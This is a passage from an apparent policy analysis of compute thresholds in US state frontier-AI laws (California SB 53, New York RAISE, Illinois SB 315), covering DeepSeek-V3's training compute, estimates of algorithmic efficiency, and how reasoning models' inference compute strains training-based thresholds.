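The definition is also unclear about whether repeated work counts toward the threshold. Large training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy. If a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and has to repeat a fifth of it, the chips perform 1.08 × 10^26. The developer is then above the threshold only if the repeated work counts, although the finished model is the same either way. Unlike the EU guidelines, the definition is also vague about compute used to generate synthetic training data.

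Future methods could make training compute harder to count. If a model keeps learning after release, its total rises for as long as people use it, and it could pass 10^26 without a new training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then using that design to train a second model below the threshold. The second model would owe its abilities partly to the first model's training, but it is hard to say how much of that compute should count toward the second model's total. They argue that each of these questions has several plausible answers and that different states could choose different ones.

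A substantially modified model needs a new transparency report, but "substantially modified" is also undefined. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so in practice it writes its own rule. A smaller frontier developer has no such rule because it has no framework.

Developers also calculate their own training compute. Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 does not require them to report passing the threshold. The state therefore cannot distinguish a company that calculates 9.5 × 10^25 operations and says nothing from one that never trained a model, which is the problem the working group had warned about.

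### The yearly review

The California Department of Technology has to review all three definitions every year, starting with recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Its aim is to keep "frontier model" and "frontier developer" pointed at the frontier and "large frontier developer" pointed at companies with ample resources. The California Department of Technology took comments from the public until 1 June 2026 and lists five matters that the law tells it to weigh:

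- thresholds in international standards and in federal law, with a duty to follow a federal definition as far as that fits the act's purposes
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, ideally before training
- how simple it is to tell
- whether outsiders can check

The last three are close to the practical problems in the California report. None of the five concerns whether models above the threshold are more dangerous than models below it. The Assembly committee expects that the department could recommend criteria based on capability, and the wording allows this, but the need for early and simple answers favours compute and revenue. The need for outside checking favours compute less clearly. Heim and Koessler rated compute highly on this, but the working group points out that outsiders can repeat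 a test on a model, while they may need to monitor the developer's chips to check its compute.

The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass as amendments. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the scope by regulation, and SB 1047 would have given a similar power to a state agency. Because each change now needs a new law, the threshold will probably change more slowly than training methods do.

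### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version was quite different from California's law. A model qualified as a frontier model if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original also covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. A large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models.

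Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version replaces the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The change matters most for companies like the start-up above, which spent $140 million on one training run but has $80 million in revenue. It would have been a large developer under the original act but is not subject to the stricter duties under the amended one. The final act also follows California on which models it covers, so the rule for distilled models appears to be gone. That rule was a rare attempt to cover small models with the abilities of large ones. A distilled model that cost $5 million is far below any threshold that now applies.

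New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or license other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. This protects a business that connects a chatbot to its website, but it gives less protection to the software company above, which retrained the model.

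Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the law uses the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million.

The Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It leaves out California's phrase about how much power that person has used, so officials would have more room to attribute the original company's operations to the software company. The text also exempts models shared mainly for outside research from release duties, while California exempts only sharing for development or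 evaluation. From 2027, a large developer must file a statement with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois, even in part. The state will publish a list of those who file, so anyone can see which companies consider themselves covered.

For now, a developer can use the same compute and revenue calculations for all three states. The Center for Data Innovation warns that legal definitions of frontier models could diverge, and wants Congress to order a federal definition based on capabilities. California's yearly review makes some divergence likely, because New York and Illinois wouldn't automatically adopt any change California made.

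### Regulating the company instead of the model

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based only on the developer rather than the model. For example, it could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They don't insist on the figure, and they leave narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, to other laws. They expect the trigger to cover the five to ten American firms they place at the frontier.

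Under SB 53, the strictness of a company's duties depends on its size, but most of those duties still concern frontier models. A large developer with a main model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a smaller one trained with 5 × 10^25 must cover only the main model in its safety framework, and it needs no transparency report for the smaller one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the law could cover everything the company does.

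They give several reasons to want that. Hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one big model. A company might have a highly capable model without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with it, and using them together would create the risk. Some risks don't come from any particular model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. SB 53 partly addresses these risks by requiring large developers' frameworks to cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights, but only for frontier models.

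A rule about companies also avoids some problems of definition, such as deciding whether a model is new or substantially modified. The law could require a covered company to report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found, and to report separately before a big decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American banking law, which regulates many institutions according to their size, because a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve products one at a time, and a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks suits a company that changes its models every few weeks, but it fits openly released models less well because the developer no longer controls the copies.

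Spending is also hard to measure. Under the sample wording, research counts only if its express or foreseeable aim is a model that can reason across many fields about as well as a person, and a company could argue about its aims for years. It is also unclear how to count hardware. A company that buys $3 billion of chips might count the whole sum in the year of purchase or $600 million a year for five years, and only the first method puts it above $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan do address the risk that a company will divide its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, as SB 53's rule on affiliates does, and with so few firms at the frontier, such a division would be easy to notice.

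The California report takes nearly the opposite view and calls generic company-level thresholds generally undesirable. Some leading AI developers have few employees, while a threshold based on overall size could cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Spending on AI research handles both problems better than head count or total revenue, and SB 53 avoids the second by testing compute first. But the working group also argues that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly risky models, and this objection applies to spending as well.

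At 2024 prices, a budget equal to the $1 billion trigger buys about 1.4 × 10^27 operations. A company could therefore spend about $700 million training a model with ten times the compute that defines a frontier model in California, and stay exempt if it kept its other research costs below $300 million. The start-up in the earlier example, which has to report serious incidents under SB 53, would have no duties under the $1 billion trigger. Neither would a company that distils a strong model from a larger one, or a small group that downloads an open model and retrains it for hacking. The same budget buys more computation each year, so exempt companies can build more powerful models unless legislators lower the trigger.

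Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the more concerning objection. They say their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, though they think the leading firms would still need rules of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

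They also discuss a mixed trigger, in which training a single model with 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law. They call this a sensible intermediate step. It would cover the start-up and a large developer's smaller models as well as its main one, but not the retailer. In a note, they cautiously consider a further trigger for any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability. That could cover the retailer, but only after someone had tested its model, and they worry that such a rule would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

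## DeepSeek-V3: strong results from little training compute

The California working group gave DeepSeek as its example of a small company with an influential model. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that anyone can download, and reported scores close to those of the best American chatbots. Training V3 took about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws.

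### V3's training compute

DeepSeek (2024) published both numbers that the 6ND formula needs. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them take part in processing any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek then trained the model to handle longer texts and put it through post-training. These stages added less than 5 percent to the chip time, so the total comes to about 3.4 × 10^24 operations if they ran at the same pace. The formula omits some operations, but the total would have to be about three times as large to reach the EU threshold.

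The gap between V3's results and its training compute soon mattered in law. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology took effect on 2 January 2025. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*, the rule prohibits certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but requires only notification for certain deals above 10^23 FLOP. On compute alone, V3 falls in the notification category.

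DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in less than two months. It estimated that the full training run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. At the price per operation that Heim and Koessler used, the same run would cost about $2.3 million, so their dollar figures for 10^25 and 10^26 operations are probably too low for a run like this one.

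### Scores at release

DeepSeek tested V3 against other openly available models before post-training, using the same settings for each. The compute figures for the other two models also come from the 6ND formula.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | Llama 3, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad exam | 64.4 | 58.3 | 52.8 |
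| MATH, competition problems | 61.6 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 65.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| RACE-High, reading comprehension | 51.3 | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| Prediction error on a public text collection (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.638 | 0.542 |

Llama 3 did worse than V3 on most of the tests despite using over 11 times as much compute, but it kept a clear lead in reading comprehension. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and Llama 3 was still very slightly better at that (last row). With about the same prediction error, V3 had much better exam and programming scores. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably accounts for part of the difference in scores.

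DeepSeek compared the post-trained V3 with two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 scored 75.9 on MMLU-Pro, between GPT-4o's 72.6 and Claude's 78.0. It also came between them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where it scored 42.0, GPT-4o 38.8 and Claude 50.8. V3 scored 90.2 on a mathematics test, well ahead of GPT-4o's 74.6 and Claude's 78.3, but its 24.9 on short factual questions was behind GPT-4o's 38.2 and Claude's 28.4. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its model's training compute, so outsiders can't say exactly how much less V3 used. DeepSeek also ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

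Later models have long since overtaken V3, but others have also scored highly with little training compute. Scher and colleagues give two examples of near-frontier models in late 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Both are openly available, and both used well below the EU threshold of training compute.

Estimating a newer open model's training compute depends on what its developer publishes, because the downloaded files show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) write in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that open-source models "by definition" have exact compute counts available, but their table of estimates has no figure for Mistral's open model because Mistral did not disclose the training details.

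### What saved compute

The largest saving came from using only part of the network for each token. Most layers of V3 contain 257 small sub-networks called experts. One of them processes every token, and a router picks 8 of the other 256 for each token by scoring how well they suit it. V3 therefore uses about 5.5 percent of its parameters per token. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same text, 18 times as much as V3. It would probably also have performed better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller than 18-fold.

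A router can easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the rest untrained. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small handicap or bonus and adjusted it during training according to how many tokens the expert received. In a trial on a smaller model, this raised the HumanEval score from 40.2 to 46.3 but lowered the MMLU exam score from 68.3 to 67.2. In another trial, training the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one raised HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7 and lowered MMLU by about a point.

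The data also helped, although it is harder to tell how much. DeepSeek added mathematics and code and removed more repeated material. It also trained the model for a long time, on 400 tokens per active parameter.

DeepSeek's engineering saved money and time but did not reduce the number of operations. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format and arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while they calculated. The EU guidelines count an 8-bit operation the same as any other, so this did not change V3's legal position. The engineering made the run practical, because training a model divided into experts involves a lot of time moving data between chips. V3's chips averaged about 340 trillion counted operations per second, not far below the 400 trillion that Meta's chips achieved with a simpler model design.

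### How fast the compute needed for an ability falls

V3 alone can't show how quickly algorithms are improving. Meta had released its largest Llama 3 model only five months earlier, and an 11-fold reduction in training compute every five months would compound to about 350-fold in a year. Most of the 11-fold gap comes from the two companies' different choices, and it is well within the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found.

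GPT-4, from March 2023, is a better starting point. Gupta and colleagues list an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for its training compute, nearly seven times V3's. That is a threefold fall per year over the 21 months between the two models. An automated judge preferred V3's answers to GPT-4's about 86 percent of the time, so V3 was clearly the better model, and the compute needed just to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster than threefold per year.

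Broader estimates of efficiency gains vary. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Older estimates of the halving time for image recognition are 16 months and about nine months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central figure of sixfold a year. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model. Then they related that score to training compute F:

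ability = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained each generation with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of

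e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on k, which differs across the three generations. The first two give annual rates of about 5-fold and 4-fold, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. A low k means that extra compute achieves little, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range, including statistical error, is 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate, also from December 2025, is 16- to 60-fold.

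Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training and longer reasoning before an answer, which can raise a score with little extra training compute, so a study based on them finds faster progress. Results also depend on which models are included. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central figure rose from 6 to 9. They also left out distilled models, and including them would probably show a steeper fall. The period studied also matters, because progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024.

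The table shows how long each rate would take to bring an ability that first needs 10^26 operations within reach of smaller training runs.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Estimate | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central figure | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, low end | 0.8 | 1.7 |
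| 60-fold | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, high end | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The highest rate can't have held for long. If it had held since GPT-4's release, then by March 2026 anyone could have matched GPT-4 with about 10^20 FLOP, or four days on a single A100 chip, and nobody has come close. A factor of between 3 and 10 a year seems more plausible over several years, though the compute needed for a particular ability could still fall much faster than average.

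Even the slow rates are fast compared with how quickly a legislature acts. If an ability first takes 3 × 10^26 operations, the compute it needs would fall to the 10^26 threshold in one year at the threefold rate and in about seven months at the sixfold rate. California reviews its definitions once a year and needs a new law to change them. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating.

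But the threshold doesn't have to fall as fast as the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler treat algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how quickly to lower it, because people may get better at defending themselves. If software companies use AI to repair their flaws before attackers find them, a model that was dangerous in 2024 may be much less so in 2027. They also point out an apparent confusion in the EU AI Act, which lists more efficient hardware as a reason to revise the threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^25 operations, but they don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations any more capable.

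### Sara Hooker's critique

Five months before V3 came out, Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too quickly, for governments to rely on. She also thought policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models, when Cohere published *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers based on her essay. It argues that ability depends on much besides compute, including cleaner data, fine-tuning and new designs, and that on some tasks models have even become worse as compute grew. Risk also depends on much besides ability, including where people use a model and how its developer trained it to behave. Doctors can use a birth-weight threshold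 to pick out infants who need extra care because the link between low weight and harm is direct and well documented, but Cohere sees no comparable evidence for AI.

V3 is better evidence for the first half of this argument than most of what the argument's supporters offered in 2024. Cohere's main examples are small models that beat large ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. But a model with few parameters can still use a great deal of training compute if its developer trains it on more text. Gupta and colleagues' figures don't measure training compute either. They show that in under a year image classifiers became more accurate while their operation count fell from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Those counts are far too low to be for training, since one A100 chip performs 17.6 billion operations in less than a ten-thousandth of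 a second. They must be for processing a single image.

Gupta and colleagues are more persuasive about specialised models. A model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 at outlining objects in pictures, which militaries can use for targeting, while a general model 18 times its size scored 73.4. A threshold near 10^25 would not cover the smaller model.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises some relevant challenges but overlooks what a threshold is for. If crossing it only leads to questions and tests, a rough guide is good enough. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise calls compute a very imperfect proxy and concludes that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. This defence works for models that a threshold covers needlessly, but not for models it misses. If V3 had a dangerous ability, a threshold of 10^25 would not have led anyone to test for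 it.

Other critics worry about incentives. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives companies another reason to find ways to use less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a company might stop training just short of the threshold and release a more error-prone model than it otherwise would have. Both are possible, but the legal incentive is probably much weaker than the commercial one. Chinese companies, for example, already had to economise on compute because American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

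### Whether the largest runs still come first

The usual reply to Hooker is that new abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's commentary concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. A new danger would then appear first in a model above the threshold, and later in copies trained with less compute.

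V3 mostly fits this account. It roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been released seven and two months earlier, respectively. Mertens and colleagues' finding that record scores have needed enormous compute also supports this account. V3's mathematics results are a partial exception, since DeepSeek claimed a new record among models that don't reason at length before answering. But OpenAI's first reasoning model was already on sale by then, and DeepSeek credits V3's gains to training data from an early version of R1.

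Reasoning models are a more serious exception. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and described as its largest model so far, scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale. That is below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released five months earlier. Every model that set a new record on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. More compute still helps when methods are the same, but a new method can put a smaller model ahead for a while.

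The reply is therefore true as a tendency, but it supports a narrower use of thresholds than its supporters sometimes suggest. A rule that applies at 10^26 operations gives officials a good chance of seeing a new ability early. If the ability is dangerous, they have perhaps one to two years before other developers can reproduce it with a tenth of the compute, and the rule would not cover those developers. The warning helps only if governments use that time, for instance to fix vulnerable software or write a rule about the ability itself.

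### Effective compute

One possible repair is to count effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the methods. If methods improve by a factor r each year, a model trained t years after a chosen starting date has

effective compute = C × r^t.

The threshold could then stay the same while the conversion rate changed. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is a better guide to risk than raw compute, but they consider it much harder to measure.

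Whether V3 exceeds an effective threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends on the rate used. Measured from GPT-4's release in March 2023, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP become 2.3 × 10^25 at the threefold rate and 7.6 × 10^25 at sixfold, both below the threshold. They become 4.2 × 10^26 at 16-fold and 4.3 × 10^27 at 60-fold, both above it. A company facing heavy duties would have good grounds to challenge whichever rate the government chose.

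An average rate would also treat every developer as equally efficient, and V3 showed that they are not. V3 came out only five months after Llama 3, so the adjustment would close only part of the 11-fold compute gap between them. Llama 3's adjusted compute would still be about seven times V3's at the threefold rate and more than five times V3's at the sixfold rate.

A regulator could instead measure how efficiently each developer's own methods use compute. The developer would train one series of small models with its current methods and another with an agreed set of older methods, then compare how much compute each set needs for the same result. The regulator would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. It would also have to assume that a compute saving found in small models carries over to large ones, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test.

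The parties would also have to agree on what counts as the same result. V3's effective compute is just below Llama 3's when measured by prediction error on the public text collection, but well above it when measured by MMLU-Pro. Choosing a set of benchmarks would settle which measure to use, but the regulator would then be ranking models by test scores and would lose the advantage of a figure that companies know before training starts.

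## Reasoning models: compute that the training count leaves out

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. If one works for longer, or tries the same problem many times, its answers improve although its training compute stays the same. The extra operations are inference compute, and the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the 2023 US order and California's SB 53 don't count them when a model is answering a user. Adjusting for better methods doesn't account for them either, because it still treats a model's ability as fixed once training ends.

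### How o1 and R1 learned to reason

OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes whatever led to good results more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much compute this training took.

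DeepSeek published far more about R1, its reasoning model from January 2025. Starting from the pre-trained V3, it first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, without any human-written examples of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, explains that DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward R1-Zero for correct answers, working code and reasoning laid out in the required format.

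R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek dealt with this in the full model. The company began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. Next it had the model write many answers, combined the best with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned the model on those. A second round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful. R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent on a mathematics benchmark and R1 scored 79.8 percent, according to Nature Asia, so the added stages improved the model's mathematics only slightly.

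R1's reasoning training cost $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek r1* puts the pre-training of V3, R1's base model, at about $5.3 million, so the reasoning training added between 5 and 6 percent to the cost. At $2 per chip-hour and the average speed of V3's training, $294,000 buys about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That brings R1's total to about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3's and well below the European threshold of 10^25.

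### Accuracy and inference compute

OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best earlier general-purpose model, solved 12 percent of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a separate scoring program raised it to 93 percent.

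OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rises smoothly in both charts, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute. The charts don't show that a unit of compute improves accuracy equally in both cases. A comment on *o1 a technical primer* points out that the two axes probably cover very different amounts, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but far less on a single answer.

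Some of the gain comes from generating many answers and choosing among them, as a programming contest shows. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra programming training and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the human contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem, chose 50 to submit and scored 213 points. Random selection would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, which is above the gold-medal threshold. The model could therefore already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system couldn't reliably pick them out.

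Repeated attempts are relevant to misuse because the results of some dangerous tasks are easy to check. Someone trying to break into a computer system can test each candidate attack on a copy of the software and keep the one that works. Someone trying to design a pathogen would need laboratory work to check each candidate, so thousands of attempts would help much less.

The gains are also uneven. o1 scored only a few points higher than GPT-4o on the MMLU exam, and human judges did not prefer its early version to GPT-4o on some writing tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a contest of unfamiliar visual puzzles, found that o1 had modest scores on them. Ord (2025) suggests in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that extra inference helps most on tasks with checkable answers and tasks that take people a long time.

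### How much training inference can replace

Researchers express the trade between training and inference in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Ord cites work from 2021 and 2023 in which ten times the inference compute often helped as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. He turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

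A tenfold increase in inference compute therefore improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 2.8), or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) similarly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and programming, the gains level off later, and using 100,000 to a million times the inference compute reduces training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They admit that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure these reductions.

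More recent work supports the same conclusion, but the rate remains uncertain. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimated that reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. Epoch warns that the figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. The estimate also combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers.

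*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers training and sampling compute together. Training takes 6ND operations, and sampling k answers takes another 2Nk for each token of their length. A smaller model uses less compute per sample, so a developer can draw more samples with the same compute. The researchers consistently found that the best combination of model size, training data and number of samples was a small model trained on far more text than the usual ratio calls for. This strengthens the commercial case for small, overtrained models, regardless of any legal thresholds.

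Developers can also use more training compute to reduce the compute a model needs at inference, though the ratio is different. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. No single ratio holds for every model and task, which makes it hard to write one into law.

### One model on several levels

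The table shows how much training compute a model run in the ordinary way would need to match a reasoning model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than V3 used. The estimates use Ord's middle rate and the two ends of the range he cites.

| Inference compute per task | Low rate (0.5) | Middle rate (0.7) | High rate (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 10 times normal | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
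| 100 times normal | 3 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 times normal | 9.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |

At the middle rate, the model performs like one above the European threshold when it uses 10 times the normal inference, and like one above the American threshold of 10^26 when it uses 1,000 times, though it legally stays below both. These figures apply only to tasks that benefit from more inference, so the same model could belong at the top level for programming and the bottom level for recalling facts.

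Heavy inference takes little total compute if it is needed only occasionally. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so generating 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each to one question takes 7.4 × 10^17 operations, or about 40 minutes on one A100 chip at full speed. Doing the same for a million questions a day would use more compute in five days than training V3 did. Ord therefore expects the first threat to come from someone who scales up inference enormously for a few important tasks.

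He thought in early 2025 that plateaus were the main obstacle, because a GPT-4-level model might gain little from 100,000 times its normal compute. But the obstacle was already shrinking, as OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, without performance levelling off.

### Adding inference to the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference into training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations per request, and its developer raises that to 10^15. They credit the model with a hundredfold increase in training compute, which brings it to 10^26 and over the European threshold. (They call the rise in inference three orders of magnitude when it is four, but the result is the same if general gains level off after three.)

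A threshold that included inference compute would have to specify whose use counts. A developer trains a model once, but every user can choose how long to run it, and users of a downloaded model need not tell anyone. Ord objects that such a threshold would have to pick out dangerous uses, whereas existing thresholds pick out dangerous objects. If the law counted the most inference that anyone might use, it would in effect lower the training threshold for every model. Pistillo and Villalobos note that hundreds of models already exceeded 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2024 and even more exceeded 10^22, too many for regulators to watch easily.

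Ord also suggests that a law could cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus those above about 10^24 whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would cover R1 but not V3 as it stood after pre-training, and officials could apply it before anyone used the model. Ord cautions that the rule is more complicated and leaves fewer clear boundaries. It would also become a simple threshold of about 10^24 as reasoning training becomes standard.

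A government could keep the threshold unchanged and monitor inference directly. Cloud companies that run models could identify customers and keep records, as some proposals would have them do for large training runs. But inference consists of a vast number of small requests, often sent by software, and monitoring them intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Companies already sell or use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but the paper finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models.

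### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it is more capable on many useful tasks such as programming and search. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

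Epoch explains that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute help at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch's rounded example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million.

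OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning experiments take more compute on a larger model, and good training problems take a while to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming. Using a smaller model let OpenAI take post-training as far as it could by August.

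The order of the two models is more certain than either figure. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and marks the estimate as low-precision. The page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, who said the company had to train across several clusters and was "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10^25, the total would be about 2 × 10^26. Outsiders therefore can't be sure whether GPT-4.5 is above or below the 10^26 threshold. A small model like GPT-5 may also have had a compute-heavy reinforcement-learning phase that nobody outside OpenAI can see.

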